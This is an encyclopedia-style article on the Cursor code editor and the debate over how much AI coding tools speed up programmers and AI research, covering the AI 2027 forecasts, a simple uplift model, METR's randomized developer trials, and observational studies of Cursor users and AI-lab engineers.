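# Cursor and the debate over superhuman coders and automated AI research

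## Cursor and the forecast of a superhuman coder

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI that software developers use to write, search and run code. The San Francisco startup Anysphere launched it in March 2023. SpaceX bought Anysphere in August 2026 and renamed the editor Grok Build on 30 November, but the best-known research on its users refers to it as Cursor.

Cursor is also cited in a debate over how soon AI that writes code will speed up AI research. People who expect this soon point to how quickly programmers and companies adopted the editor. Sceptics point to a 2025 trial by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, in which developers using Cursor worked more slowly with AI than without it. The two sides disagree about coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of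 1x means the AI has no effect, and 2x means the same work takes half the time.

### From completing lines to carrying out tasks

Four MIT classmates, Michael Truell, Sualeh Asif, Arvid Lunnemark and Aman Sanger, founded Anysphere in 2022. According to Contrary Research, which profiles startups, they first planned to build autocompletion for mechanical engineers' design software. They turned to programming in mid-2022 because they thought GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that ran as a plug-in inside other editors, was improving too slowly. They built their editor by modifying Visual Studio Code, a free Microsoft editor that about 74% of developers used in 2024. This let Visual Studio Code users carry over their settings and extensions.

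Cursor's earlier feature, Tab, suggests the next edit while the programmer types, and the programmer accepts it with the Tab key. The later Agent Mode carries out tasks described in ordinary language. If asked to add a menu bar to a website, for example, it searches for the relevant files, breaks the job into steps, edits the code, checks the result and presents the changes for the programmer to accept or reject. A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a programming task over many steps in this way, editing files and running code. Fortune (2026) described Cursor 3, released in April 2026, as a further move toward agents and an answer to Anthropic's rival product, Claude Code. A finding about "Cursor users" can therefore concern people who accept suggested edits or people who hand over whole tasks, depending on its date.

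Cursor also depends on language models, which other companies have supplied for most of its history. Cursor has supplied the harness, the software that finds the relevant code, passes it to a model and applies the model's edits. In September 2025 users could choose among 33 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Cursor did not release Composer, its main in-house model, until that October. Tomasz Tunguz, a venture investor, pointed out in April 2026 that Cursor's suppliers also sold competing products, which squeezed its margins.

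None of this slowed Cursor's growth. Walker (2025), in *Cursor Achieved 1M to 1B in Revenue in Just Two Years*, found no precedent in software for that rise. Cursor announced in November 2025 that its annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) had passed $1 billion and that it served millions of developers. Contrary Research put its daily users at over a million that December. By April 2026, annualized revenue was $2 billion, according to PitchBook (2026). In June, Sophia and Soni (2026), in *SpaceX to buy AI coding startup Cursor for US$60 billion*, reported company data showing roughly $2.6 billion from business customers. These figures are a good measure of demand but a poor measure of how much Cursor speeds up engineers, because a company pays the same subscription whether its engineers finish their work twice as fast or 5% faster.

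The sale grew out of a need for computing power. In April 2026 SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, obtained an option either to buy Cursor for $60 billion or to pay $10 billion for joint work. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that SpaceX's AI division had trained its Grok 4.5 model alongside Cursor. The purchase took effect on 14 August, according to Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026). Cursor said in its statement on the deal that it would gain access to the world's largest fleet of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and could build stronger models that cost less to run.

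Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the editor kept its agent harness when the name changed. The new name covers both the former Cursor editor and a SpaceX tool that programmers use from a text terminal. According to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026), the terminal tool now also runs models from Anthropic and Google. OpenAI had planned to cut off access to its models on 12 November but extended access without naming a new end date.

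### Why faster coding could mean faster AI research

AI companies improve their models largely by running experiments, each of which needs code. If AI writes that code faster, a company can test more ideas. Some of those ideas lead to better training methods, which produce better AI, which writes the next round of code even faster. On this argument, a coding product is an early stage of AI speeding up its own development.

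The best-known version of the argument is AI 2027, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. By early 2026, the company's algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI assistants. In January 2027, a new model triples the pace.

AI 2027 calls this ratio the AI R&D progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means a company makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The measure includes the time experiments take to run, as well as the time people spend thinking and coding. It covers only improved algorithms, which the forecast puts at about half of AI progress, with the rest coming from more computing power. So a multiplier of 1.5 would make overall AI progress only about 25% faster if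 computing power kept growing at the same rate.

Coding uplift is easily confused with the progress multiplier, but is normally much larger. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the study behind the scenario's dates, gives an example in which a 50% gain in researchers' productivity might make algorithmic progress only 15% faster, because experiments still have to wait for chips. A trial in which programmers finish their tasks 50% sooner would therefore not show that AI research had sped up by anything close to 50%.

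The scenario's main narrative of 2025 and 2026 does not mention Cursor. It describes coding agents in general, which take instructions through workplace chat and sometimes save hours or even days. The timelines study likewise gives an estimate for a whole class of tools. Jurkovic guessed that the chatbots and copilots of 2022–2024 sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30%, and Lifland roughly agreed. Cursor entered the debate as the most visible of these tools, and as one whose users researchers could study.

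### What counts as a superhuman coder

Lifland and Jurkovic estimate when AI will reach one milestone, the superhuman coder (SC). Their definition requires that an AI company be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers. Each agent must, on average, complete the coding tasks of AI research 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. Speed means how quickly the agent finishes tasks, not how quickly it types or "thinks". The tasks must include those in any researcher's specialty.

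The definition covers writing the code for an experiment but not deciding which experiment to run. Lifland and Jurkovic expect the first SC to judge such matters at least as well as an average frontier researcher, but the definition does not require it.

At a company with 100 research engineers, a superhuman coder would amount to 3,000 agents, each finishing in an hour what takes the best engineer 30 hours. In theory, that is 900 times the coding capacity of 100 engineers as good as the best one. But in a worked example, Lifland and Jurkovic use a progress multiplier of 8.5 for the superhuman coder. Almost all the extra coding capacity fails to produce faster progress, because ideas and computing power do not increase along with the number of programmers.

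To forecast a date, they started from METR's measurements of time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled human) that an AI completes at a stated success rate. In March 2025 the leading model's horizon at 80% success was 15 minutes, and they assumed it doubled about every four and a half months. Jurkovic's median estimate of the horizon an SC needs was a month and a half of work. Lifland's was ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. If the doubling time is constant, the difference between those medians is enough to move the SC's arrival by more than two years.

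Their second method started from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which METR had compared AI with human experts. Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when AI would reach the top of that benchmark, then added the months it would need to close the remaining gaps between the benchmark and real work. Three forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, also contributed estimates. The group differed most over messy conditions. Jurkovic allowed 3 months for AI to manage without ready-made tests and clear instructions, Lifland 6 and FutureSearch 18. For large, complicated codebases, Jurkovic and Lifland each allowed 3 months and FutureSearch 11. Much of the later argument about Cursor is also about whether skill at tidy tasks carries over to work in a large codebase that people have built up over years.

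### How the dates moved

The year in AI 2027's title was the one its authors thought most likely, but their medians (the dates by which they gave the milestone even odds) were somewhat later. The forecasts since then are listed below.

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Nikola Jurkovic | Superhuman coder | 2028 |
| April 2025 | Eli Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
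| April 2025 | FutureSearch | Superhuman coder | 2033 |
| December 2025 | Daniel Kokotajlo | Automated coder | late 2029 |
| December 2025 | Eli Lifland | Automated coder | early 2032 |
| Spring 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo | Automated coder | mid-2028 |
| Spring 2026 | Eli Lifland | Automated coder | mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Ege Erdil | Full automation | 2040 |

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, switched to forecasting the Automated Coder (AC), the point at which a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The AC is a somewhat weaker condition than the SC and does not require 30 times the speed or 30 times the workforce. Lifland's median moved from 2030 for the harder milestone to 2032 for the easier one, so the revision was larger than the two years shown in the table.

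Much of the change came from lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. The original forecast contained a programming error in this calculation. Lifland and Jurkovic later explained that, with a multiplier of 1.1 today and 8.5 at the superhuman coder stage, their method should have given 1.87 at the halfway mark, but the code gave 3.06. AI therefore sped up its own development too early in the simulation, which brought the median forward by about nine months. The new model also allowed for research getting harder as the easy discoveries run out.

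The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecast dates earlier again. Kokotajlo used new METR measurements to shorten his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from five and a half months to four. He also cut the horizon that an AC needs from three years to one because one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, seemed so impressive. With a four-month doubling time, the second change moves the forecast about six months earlier. The update also mentioned, as commercial evidence, that Claude Code had reached $2.5 billion in annualized revenue nine months after its release.

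Erdil gave a much later date in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026. His median for full automation was 2040, though he also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His date differs from Kokotajlo's and Lifland's partly because full automation requires more than automated coding. The AI Futures Project explained in the summer of 2026 that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts also assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

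### Present uplift and the date of the automated coder

That summer the AI Futures Project also changed its main evidence. Forecasts based on time horizon had two weaknesses. Nobody knew what horizon an AC would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagreed about how sharply the trend would bend upward. The forecasters now combine three methods, based on time horizon, the leading AI developer's revenue and coding uplift, and they give uplift the most weight. The revenue method excludes Cursor's sales because it counts only the leading developer's revenue.

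All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. This agreement is weak evidence because the same people chose the inputs to all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have leaned toward their existing views without noticing. Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before settling on uplift figures.

That simple model has three inputs: today's uplift, the uplift at which the AC arrives, and the time in which the quantity (uplift − 1) doubles. Subtracting 1 leaves only the gain from AI, which is zero when AI makes no difference. If $U_0$ is the uplift today, $U_{AC}$ the uplift at the AC and $D$ the doubling time, the wait is

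$$t = D \cdot \log_2\left(\frac{U_{AC}-1}{U_0-1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo's current median, as of summer 2026, is 2x, between a rough lower bound of 1.04x from a METR study of developers and the 4x average that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt also privately gave Kokotajlo an estimate of 1.7x for AI research labour as a whole, which suggests a higher figure for coding alone.

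The doubling time of five months is a compromise as well. Anthropic's surveys, taken at face value, show uplift rising from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, a doubling about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to three and a half months because the later survey concerned an unusually strong model, and Kokotajlo chose five partly in deference to colleagues who sensed slower growth. The forecasters argue that the trend holds even if staff exaggerate, as long as they do so by a steady amount. But the first figure is a median among heavy users of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean, so some of the apparent growth could come from comparing different statistics.

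Kokotajlo uses a 20x speed-up for the AC itself. The project's full model gives 32x, which the forecasters consider a little high. A reader objected under the post that a speed-up of human programmers, however large, doesn't show that AI could do the work without them. The objection has some force, since an engineer who is 20 times faster may still be doing the one part that the AI cannot. The full model handles this by assuming that AI eventually takes over every coding task, including the last ones that people do better.

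With Kokotajlo's figures, the gain from AI (uplift minus 1) starts at 1 and has to reach 19. Uplift is 3x after five months, 5x after ten, 9x after fifteen and 17x after twenty, and it passes 20x at about 21 months, in the spring of 2028. If uplift starts at 4x instead, this takes about 13 months, which puts the AC in the second half of 2027. If it starts at 1.04x, it takes about 44 months, until early 2030. The last two results are our own arithmetic, not forecasts by the AI Futures Project, and Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as something like a floor, not a likely value.

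The two extreme starting points give dates 31 months apart, even with the same growth rate and target. Changing the target matters far less. From a start of 2x, raising it to 32x adds less than four months. The doubling time has a larger effect, and shortening it from five months to three and a half cuts the wait from 21 months to 15. When the measured uplift is low, small differences in it change the forecast a lot. A programmer would hardly notice whether AI made the day's work 4% or 8% faster, but in this model the difference is one doubling, or five months.

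## Controlled experiments on developers using Cursor and later tools

The most direct way to measure coding uplift is to randomize when programmers may use AI and compare how long their work takes. METR has run three experiments along these lines since early 2025. In the first two, developers did some of their tasks without AI. In the third, all developers had AI, and METR randomized only which model they got.

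### The 2025 trial

In most earlier experiments, AI had helped programmers. In one, they wrote a very basic web server 56% faster with an AI assistant. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, doubted that this carried over to ordinary work. Few software tasks are like that one, and AI models were probably trained on a lot of similar code. Other studies followed real work but counted lines of code or pull requests (proposed code changes that other developers review before merging them into a project). AI can raise those counts without anyone getting more done, for example by writing longer code that does the same thing.

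Becker and colleagues therefore timed tasks that developers had defined in advance. They recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and paid them $150 an hour to fix bugs and add features in projects they already contributed to. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years. Each developer listed tasks of up to two hours and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

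When AI was allowed, developers could use any tools they chose, or none. METR supplied Cursor Pro and a short training session, and most developers worked in Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and reported how many hours each task took, including time spent addressing reviewers' comments.

To estimate the effect of AI, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

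$$\log T = \alpha + \beta \cdot \mathrm{AI} + \delta \log F + \varepsilon$$

where $T$ is the time a task took, $F$ is the developer's forecast of the time it would take without AI, and $\mathrm{AI}$ is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. The term $\varepsilon$ stands for random variation. The percentage change in time due to AI is then $e^{\beta} - 1$. Including the forecast adjusts for how hard each task was, which turned out to matter. On a simple comparison of averages, the AI-allowed tasks took 34% longer, but chance had made them slightly harder. After the adjustment they took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. That is a coding uplift of about 0.84x.

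The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts, whom METR paid more for better guesses, were further off. The 34 economics experts predicted a 39% cut on average, and the 54 machine-learning experts 38%. Although the developers misjudged the effect of AI, they could tell long tasks from short ones, and their forecasts of how long tasks would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

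### Why AI slowed the developers down

The slowdown is odd because nobody had to use AI. A developer who noticed it wasting time could have gone back to working by hand, which should have kept the effect near zero. Becker and colleagues think the developers didn't notice. They list over-optimism about AI as one of five likely causes, chosen from 21 candidates, but warn that the trial was too small to test each cause properly. The other four are that the developers knew their code so well that AI had little to add, the projects were large and complicated, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge, such as which odd-looking line had to stay because older data depended on it.

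Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor, and one reported wasting at least an hour on an attempt before throwing it all away. In the screen recordings METR analysed, when developers were allowed to use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it.

Domenic Denicola, who maintains jsdom, a JavaScript version of much of a web browser, did 19 of the tasks and described the experience in an essay. Cursor's agent would write three or four good tests in a row and then go off course, and Denicola had to restart it with the same carefully worded prompt. It also kept ignoring the style of neighbouring files, which matters far more in a project with a million lines than in a new one. Denicola treated getting the agent to do repetitive work with as little help as possible as a kind of game, and found it more fun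 than typing similar code repeatedly, but doubts that it was faster. The enjoyment may partly explain why 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the trial.

### What sceptics took from the trial

People who doubt that automation is close drew two lessons from this. One was that programmers' reports of their own speed are unreliable. The forecaster Peter Wildeford thought this was the biggest takeaway, and METR became more pessimistic about using staff surveys to track how much AI speeds up research inside AI companies. The same doubt came up in November 2025, when Anthropic reported that heavy users' median estimate of the uplift from its new Claude Opus 4.5 model was 2x. A user of the forum LessWrong, wunan, pointed to a comment by Hjalmar Wijk, RE-Bench's first author, who suspected that such figures were inflated. One reader cited METR's trial as a reason to doubt that the true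 gain was above 50%.

The trial shows that people can be wrong about the direction of the effect as well as its size. The developers believed their uplift was 1.25x when it was 0.84x, an overestimate of about half. The same error would shrink a reported 2x to roughly 1.3x, but there is no particular reason to expect the same proportional error from other people with other models, so the trial doesn't supply a correction factor.

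Becker and colleagues also took the slowdown as some evidence that AI does worse in real projects than its benchmark scores suggest. Wildeford connected this to time horizon, the measure behind the AI 2027 forecasts. METR had compared AI with contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues as a project's own maintainers did. The same AI would have had a much shorter horizon if METR had compared it with maintainers. Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, said the trial had lengthened his timelines somewhat.

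The result's relevance to AI research depends on whether engineers at AI companies resemble these 16 developers. Those engineers are also experienced, and one commenter argued that much of the value of automated coding would come from speeding up experienced people. But research code is often disposable. Roon, a pseudonymous AI researcher, wrote that very good programmers who want control over every line get the least from AI, and that research coders who care less about control gain much more. Denicola's complaints about style would matter little to these research coders.

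### Practice, familiar code and old models

Critics of the trial focused on how little practice the developers had with Cursor. Only 44% had used it before, although 93% had used tools such as ChatGPT. Emmett Shear, a co-founder of Twitch, argued that using Cursor well is a separate skill that takes a long time to learn, and that the trial was weak evidence about practised users. Shear pointed out that only one of the 16 developers had more than a week's experience with it, and that this developer was faster with AI. Quentin Anthony, whose 38% speed-up was the largest of any participant, also blamed habits such as hoping that AI would solve a whole problem at the press of a button and getting distracted while it ran.

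Shear's best piece of evidence has since weakened. METR originally counted one developer with more than 50 hours in Cursor, who was about 25% faster with AI. A second participant later told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial. AI slowed this developer down, and the average effect for the two is roughly zero. Becker and colleagues also found no clear improvement over the first 50 hours, and AI slowed developers who had already used Cursor about as much as it slowed the rest. Denicola had little experience of coding agents but doubts that this mattered much, because agent mode was easy to learn. Two people are too few to settle whether hundreds of hours of practice help, but inexperience looks like a weaker explanation for the slowdown now than when METR published the trial.

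Other limits on the result are harder to dispute. Becker and colleagues warn against applying it to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might help a great deal. Within the trial, AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of task they knew best, and one developer estimated that it saved three hours when first using an unfamiliar tool. The models were also early ones, since developers finished most of the tasks in February and March 2025. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant who works on LessWrong's code was struck by how much more capable models had become since then.

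The trial also does not isolate Cursor's effect. On tasks where AI was allowed, developers had Cursor's AI features, language models from other companies and sometimes a web chatbot. They had none of these on the remaining tasks, so the 19% slowdown reflects the combined effect of all the tools. To isolate Cursor's effect, METR would have had to give everyone the same model and vary the editor. METR could rule out an unfamiliar editor as the cause of the slowdown, because developers who used nearly identical editors under both conditions still took 24% longer with AI.

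### The second trial and the missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as coding agents such as Claude Code were spreading among open-source developers. Ten of the original participants returned, and 47 new ones joined from a wider range of projects, some of them small and recent. Together they contributed more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported these results, shown here beside those of the first trial:

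| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Coding uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| Second trial, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| Second trial, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

The result for the new developers matches the 1.04x that Kokotajlo uses as a rough lower bound in the uplift model. Both of the second trial's intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with AI having no effect. Some posts still presented the −18% as proof of an 18% productivity gain. Bowley (2026) rejected that reading in *METR's developer productivity research*. METR considers the data unreliable. It also thinks the true effect was probably larger than the trial suggests, because of the people and tasks missing from it.

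Randomization allows a fair comparison among the tasks in a trial, but it can't correct for tasks that developers leave out. Participants had to accept being randomly barred from using AI on about half their tasks. By late 2025 more developers were refusing, and they tended to be the ones who expected the most from AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

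Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI cuts the time by 5% on eight of them and by 80% on the other two. Using AI on all ten saves 4 of the 20 hours, or 20%. If the developer leaves the two tasks on which AI helps most out of the trial, the measured saving is only 5%, even if METR randomizes the other eight fairly.

Lower pay probably made this worse. METR had cut the rate from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to work without AI, though its interviews and surveys led it to attribute more of the problem to rising expectations of AI. Some developers were also less likely to finish a task after learning that they couldn't use AI on it, and one finished no such tasks.

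Agents also made it harder to measure how long a task took. If an agent works for an hour, the developer might spend ten minutes instructing it and checking its code, and the other fifty on something unrelated. The task time is then either ten minutes or an hour, depending on what the developer counts, and several participants found such times hard to report. Denicola had already suggested that the best hope of large gains was running many agents in parallel, which the first trial was not set up to measure.

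METR's argument about missing tasks assumes that developers hold back the tasks on which AI helps most, but the first trial showed that they can badly misjudge how much it helps. A reanalysis of METR's data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), offers some support for the assumption. It pooled all the developers and estimated a time saving of 6%. On tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, the saving was 12%, against 5% on the rest. Developers' expectations therefore seem to partly predict which tasks gain most, even if they exaggerate the gains. But TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it showed a larger difference, so the gap may be overstated.

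TFD also tried a rough and deliberately generous correction, which assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the most favourable cases in the data. The largest estimated time saving for any one developer was 25%. The correction gave an overall saving of 20%, or an uplift of 1.25x. It can't account for tasks with far larger gains than any developers submitted, such as those that take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Becker and colleagues think AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but they consider their data very weak evidence of how much.

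Agents also change which tasks people take on, so even complete records would not settle what counts as uplift. In a later post on this problem, METR (2026) distinguished three measures: how much AI speeds up old tasks, how much it speeds up new ones, and how much it adds to the value of the work. METR gave reasons to expect the speedup to be lowest for old tasks and highest for new ones, with the gain in value in between.

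Old tasks are those people did before they had AI, and new tasks are those they do with it. Suppose AI lets a programmer build in one hour a tool that would take ten by hand. The uplift on that task is 10x, but without AI the programmer would have spent those ten hours on something more useful, so the gain in value is smaller. Timing only old tasks understates the gain in value, because it leaves out the benefit of switching to work that AI does well. Some developers in the second trial said they had begun choosing different tasks because of agents, so their times fit none of the three measures exactly. METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately in its survey of technical workers.

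### One task, two models

METR considered several ways to reduce the selection problem. It could assign each person to work either with or without AI for the whole trial, which would remove some of the incentive to hold back tasks but lead even more people to refuse to take part. It could also run shorter, better-paid experiments, or give everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of the fixed-task approach in which nobody had to work without AI.

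METR randomly assigned participants to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run as fast as possible. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing AI model. With Fable 5, participants took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8x.

METR set the task, so participants couldn't hold back tasks, and they had little reason to refuse to take part when both groups had a capable model. The work was also closer to AI research than most tasks in the earlier trials, since a lab with faster training scripts can run more experiments on the same chips. But it was a single task with one clear measure of success, running time, so an AI could try one change after another and see at once whether it helped. Cursor's users lost time in 2025 on a different kind of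 work, where code that ran could still break a project's unwritten rules.

The 1.8x also compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.6. Fable 5's uplift over working without AI would be 1.8 times Opus 4.6's uplift on the same task, which the pilot did not measure. If Opus 4.6 made people twice as fast, Fable 5 would make them 3.6 times as fast, but if Opus 4.6 made them only 1.1 times as fast, Fable 5 would make them about twice as fast.

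The difference matters for the uplift model, which tracks the gain over working without AI. In the first case the gain rises from 1 to 2.6, or about 1.4 doublings. In the second it rises from 0.1 to roughly 1, or more than three doublings. To find out which case is closer to the truth, METR would need a third group that does the task without AI. Developers may be more willing to give up AI for eight hours than they were for half of their ordinary work.

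## What records of real work show, from Cursor's users to an AI lab

Records of finished work avoid the problem that weakened METR's second trial, because nobody has to give up AI to appear in them. They also cover many more people over many more months. But without random assignment, researchers need another group or period to show what would have happened without AI. Most of these records count output, such as pull requests or lines of code, instead of time spent.

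### Two studies of Cursor's users

In November 2025 Cursor publicized a University of Chicago study which found that companies merged 39% more pull requests after Cursor's agent became the default. Its author, Suproteem Sarkar, analyzed data from 1,000 organizations that used Cursor, according to *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* in RDEL, a newsletter for engineering managers. Cursor had released the agent in November 2024 and made it the default in February 2025.

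Cursor chose that date, which makes the evidence stronger because the timing did not depend on when any one company was about to take on more work. But Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the same month, so some of the increase may have come from a better model.

Sarkar also looked at what people asked the agent to do. In nearly two-thirds of first messages, users asked it to write code, LeadDev reported, while in others they asked it to explain errors or draw up a plan. Experienced programmers made more of these other requests. They also accepted more of the agent's code, by 6% for each standard deviation of experience, according to Plushcap, which summarizes company blogs. In METR's 2025 trial, by contrast, experienced developers rejected most suggestions and lost time. These results don't necessarily conflict, because METR's developers knew their particular projects unusually well,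 which is different from long general experience, and a high acceptance rate doesn't show that anyone finished sooner.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found a much shorter-lived gain in open-source projects. The researchers searched GitHub for configuration files containing a project's instructions for Cursor's AI, and treated the date of the first such file as the date of adoption. They found 806 projects, most of which adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025. The median project had three contributors. They compared these projects with 1,380 that had not adopted Cursor, matched on programming language, age and recent activity.

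They then compared how the two groups changed. Suppose a project writes 1,000 lines a month before adopting Cursor and 1,500 afterwards, while similar projects go from 1,000 to 1,200 over the same months. The adopter would probably have reached about 1,200 anyway, so the estimated effect of Cursor is the increase from 1,200 to 1,500, or 25%. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would have developed in parallel without Cursor. He and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups' trends before adoption, but that check can't detect developers who install Cursor just as they begin a burst of work, which would also look like a gain that soon fades.

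Projects that adopted Cursor added 28.6% more lines of code on average. Nearly all of the increase came early. These projects added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but showed no significant gain after the second. Commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 55% in the first month and 14.5% in the second, but averaged only 2.6% higher over the whole period, an increase indistinguishable from zero.

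The effects on quality lasted longer. Warnings from a program that scans code for likely faults rose by 30%, and a measure of how hard the code is to understand rose by 42%. The extra warnings came mostly from the projects' larger size, since projects that grew equally fast without Cursor collected about as many. But even after He and colleagues adjusted for size, Cursor projects were about 9% more complex. The complexity measure was designed for code that people write and read, though, and it may penalize patterns that cause an AI little trouble.

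Messier code slows down later work, but the measured increases in complexity and warnings were far too small to cancel Cursor's effect. He and colleagues estimate that this would take about a threefold increase in complexity or about a fivefold increase in warnings. They think the gain also faded because many developers tried Cursor, got frustrated and stopped. Projects did keep some of their extra speed in months when developers were still editing their Cursor configuration, a sign of continued use.

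### Why the results differ

Both results can be right, because Sarkar studied organizations, while He and colleagues studied mostly small open-source projects. He and colleagues suggest two reasons why their pattern might not hold in companies. Volunteers can drop a tool as soon as it annoys them, but a company that has paid for licences and training may keep its staff using the agent through the frustrating period. A company is also more likely to require tests and code review, which could catch bad code before it slows anyone down.

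The studies also count different things. The median project in the GitHub sample had 209 commits but only 18 pull requests, so most of its work did not go through pull requests. The studies cover different periods too, since many of the GitHub projects adopted Cursor before its agent existed or became the default. This difference probably matters less, because He and colleagues got similar results for earlier and later adopters.

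Neither study compares Cursor with programming without AI. At least 382 of the 806 GitHub projects may have used other AI tools, mostly GitHub Copilot, and some of the comparison projects probably did too. The 28.6% is therefore the effect of adding Cursor to whatever developers were already using. Sarkar's 39% likewise reflects a change in how companies used Cursor after the agent became the default. The gain over working without AI could be larger.

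More merged code also doesn't necessarily mean more valuable software. MIT Sloan described a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers that divided their work into six stages, from writing lines of code to releasing a finished product. AI tools worked well in the early stages, but people still had to step in for some mechanical tasks that AI does badly. Lines of code belong to the first stage and merged pull requests to the fifth. Neither count shows whether a company released a better product, let alone whether AI research advanced faster.

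Coding uplift is hard to infer from output, even when the programmers are AI researchers. In a note on Anthropic, METR (2026) considered what an eightfold increase in researchers' code output would imply. AI might make coding at least 23 times faster, but extra code might be worth little without other work, such as deciding what to test. Researchers would then move their time to that other work and write eight times as much code in about a third of the time they used to spend on it. Alternatively, the uplift might be much lower and the value of extra code high. If coding were only four times faster, for example, researchers would have to spend twice as long on it to produce eight times as much. These two cases would give very different dates in the AI Futures Project's uplift model.

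### Days that no engineer could match by hand

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tried to measure programmers' output in working time, using the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and focusing on 41 core contributors. Three AI models read each merged pull request and estimated how long an experienced engineer who already knew the code would take to make the same change without AI. Epoch divided the median estimate evenly among the days on which the contributor had committed parts of the change.

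The results for each contributor's working days were as follows.

| Quarter | Contributor-days | 12 or more unaided hours | 24 or more unaided hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

In the second quarter of 2026, about 8% of days contained more work than an engineer could do by hand in 24 hours. The 2% figure for a year earlier represents only two days, so the 1% figure for late 2025 is a more reliable baseline, and it makes the increase look steeper.

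The trend in estimated hours is more reliable than the levels. The three models ranked pull requests in almost the same order, but for the median pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest, so one model could estimate 24 hours of work for a day that another puts at 10. Assigning hours by commit date may also exaggerate the peaks, because if an engineer works on something all week but commits it on Friday, all the hours are counted on Friday. Neither problem would by itself produce the increase since 2025, but a shift toward more elaborate code might. If AI now writes more elaborate code than necessary, as He and colleagues found in Cursor projects, the three models would count the unnecessary parts as work.

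Epoch treats its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built something simpler or nothing at all. On about three-quarters of days, the work would still have taken less than 12 hours without AI, so the extreme days are a poor guide to the average uplift. Codex is also a coding product, so faster work on it shows what engineers at an AI company can do with AI, but not how quickly that company's models improve.

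### METR's assessment of Anthropic

To study the pace of AI research more directly, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) the following week. The team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

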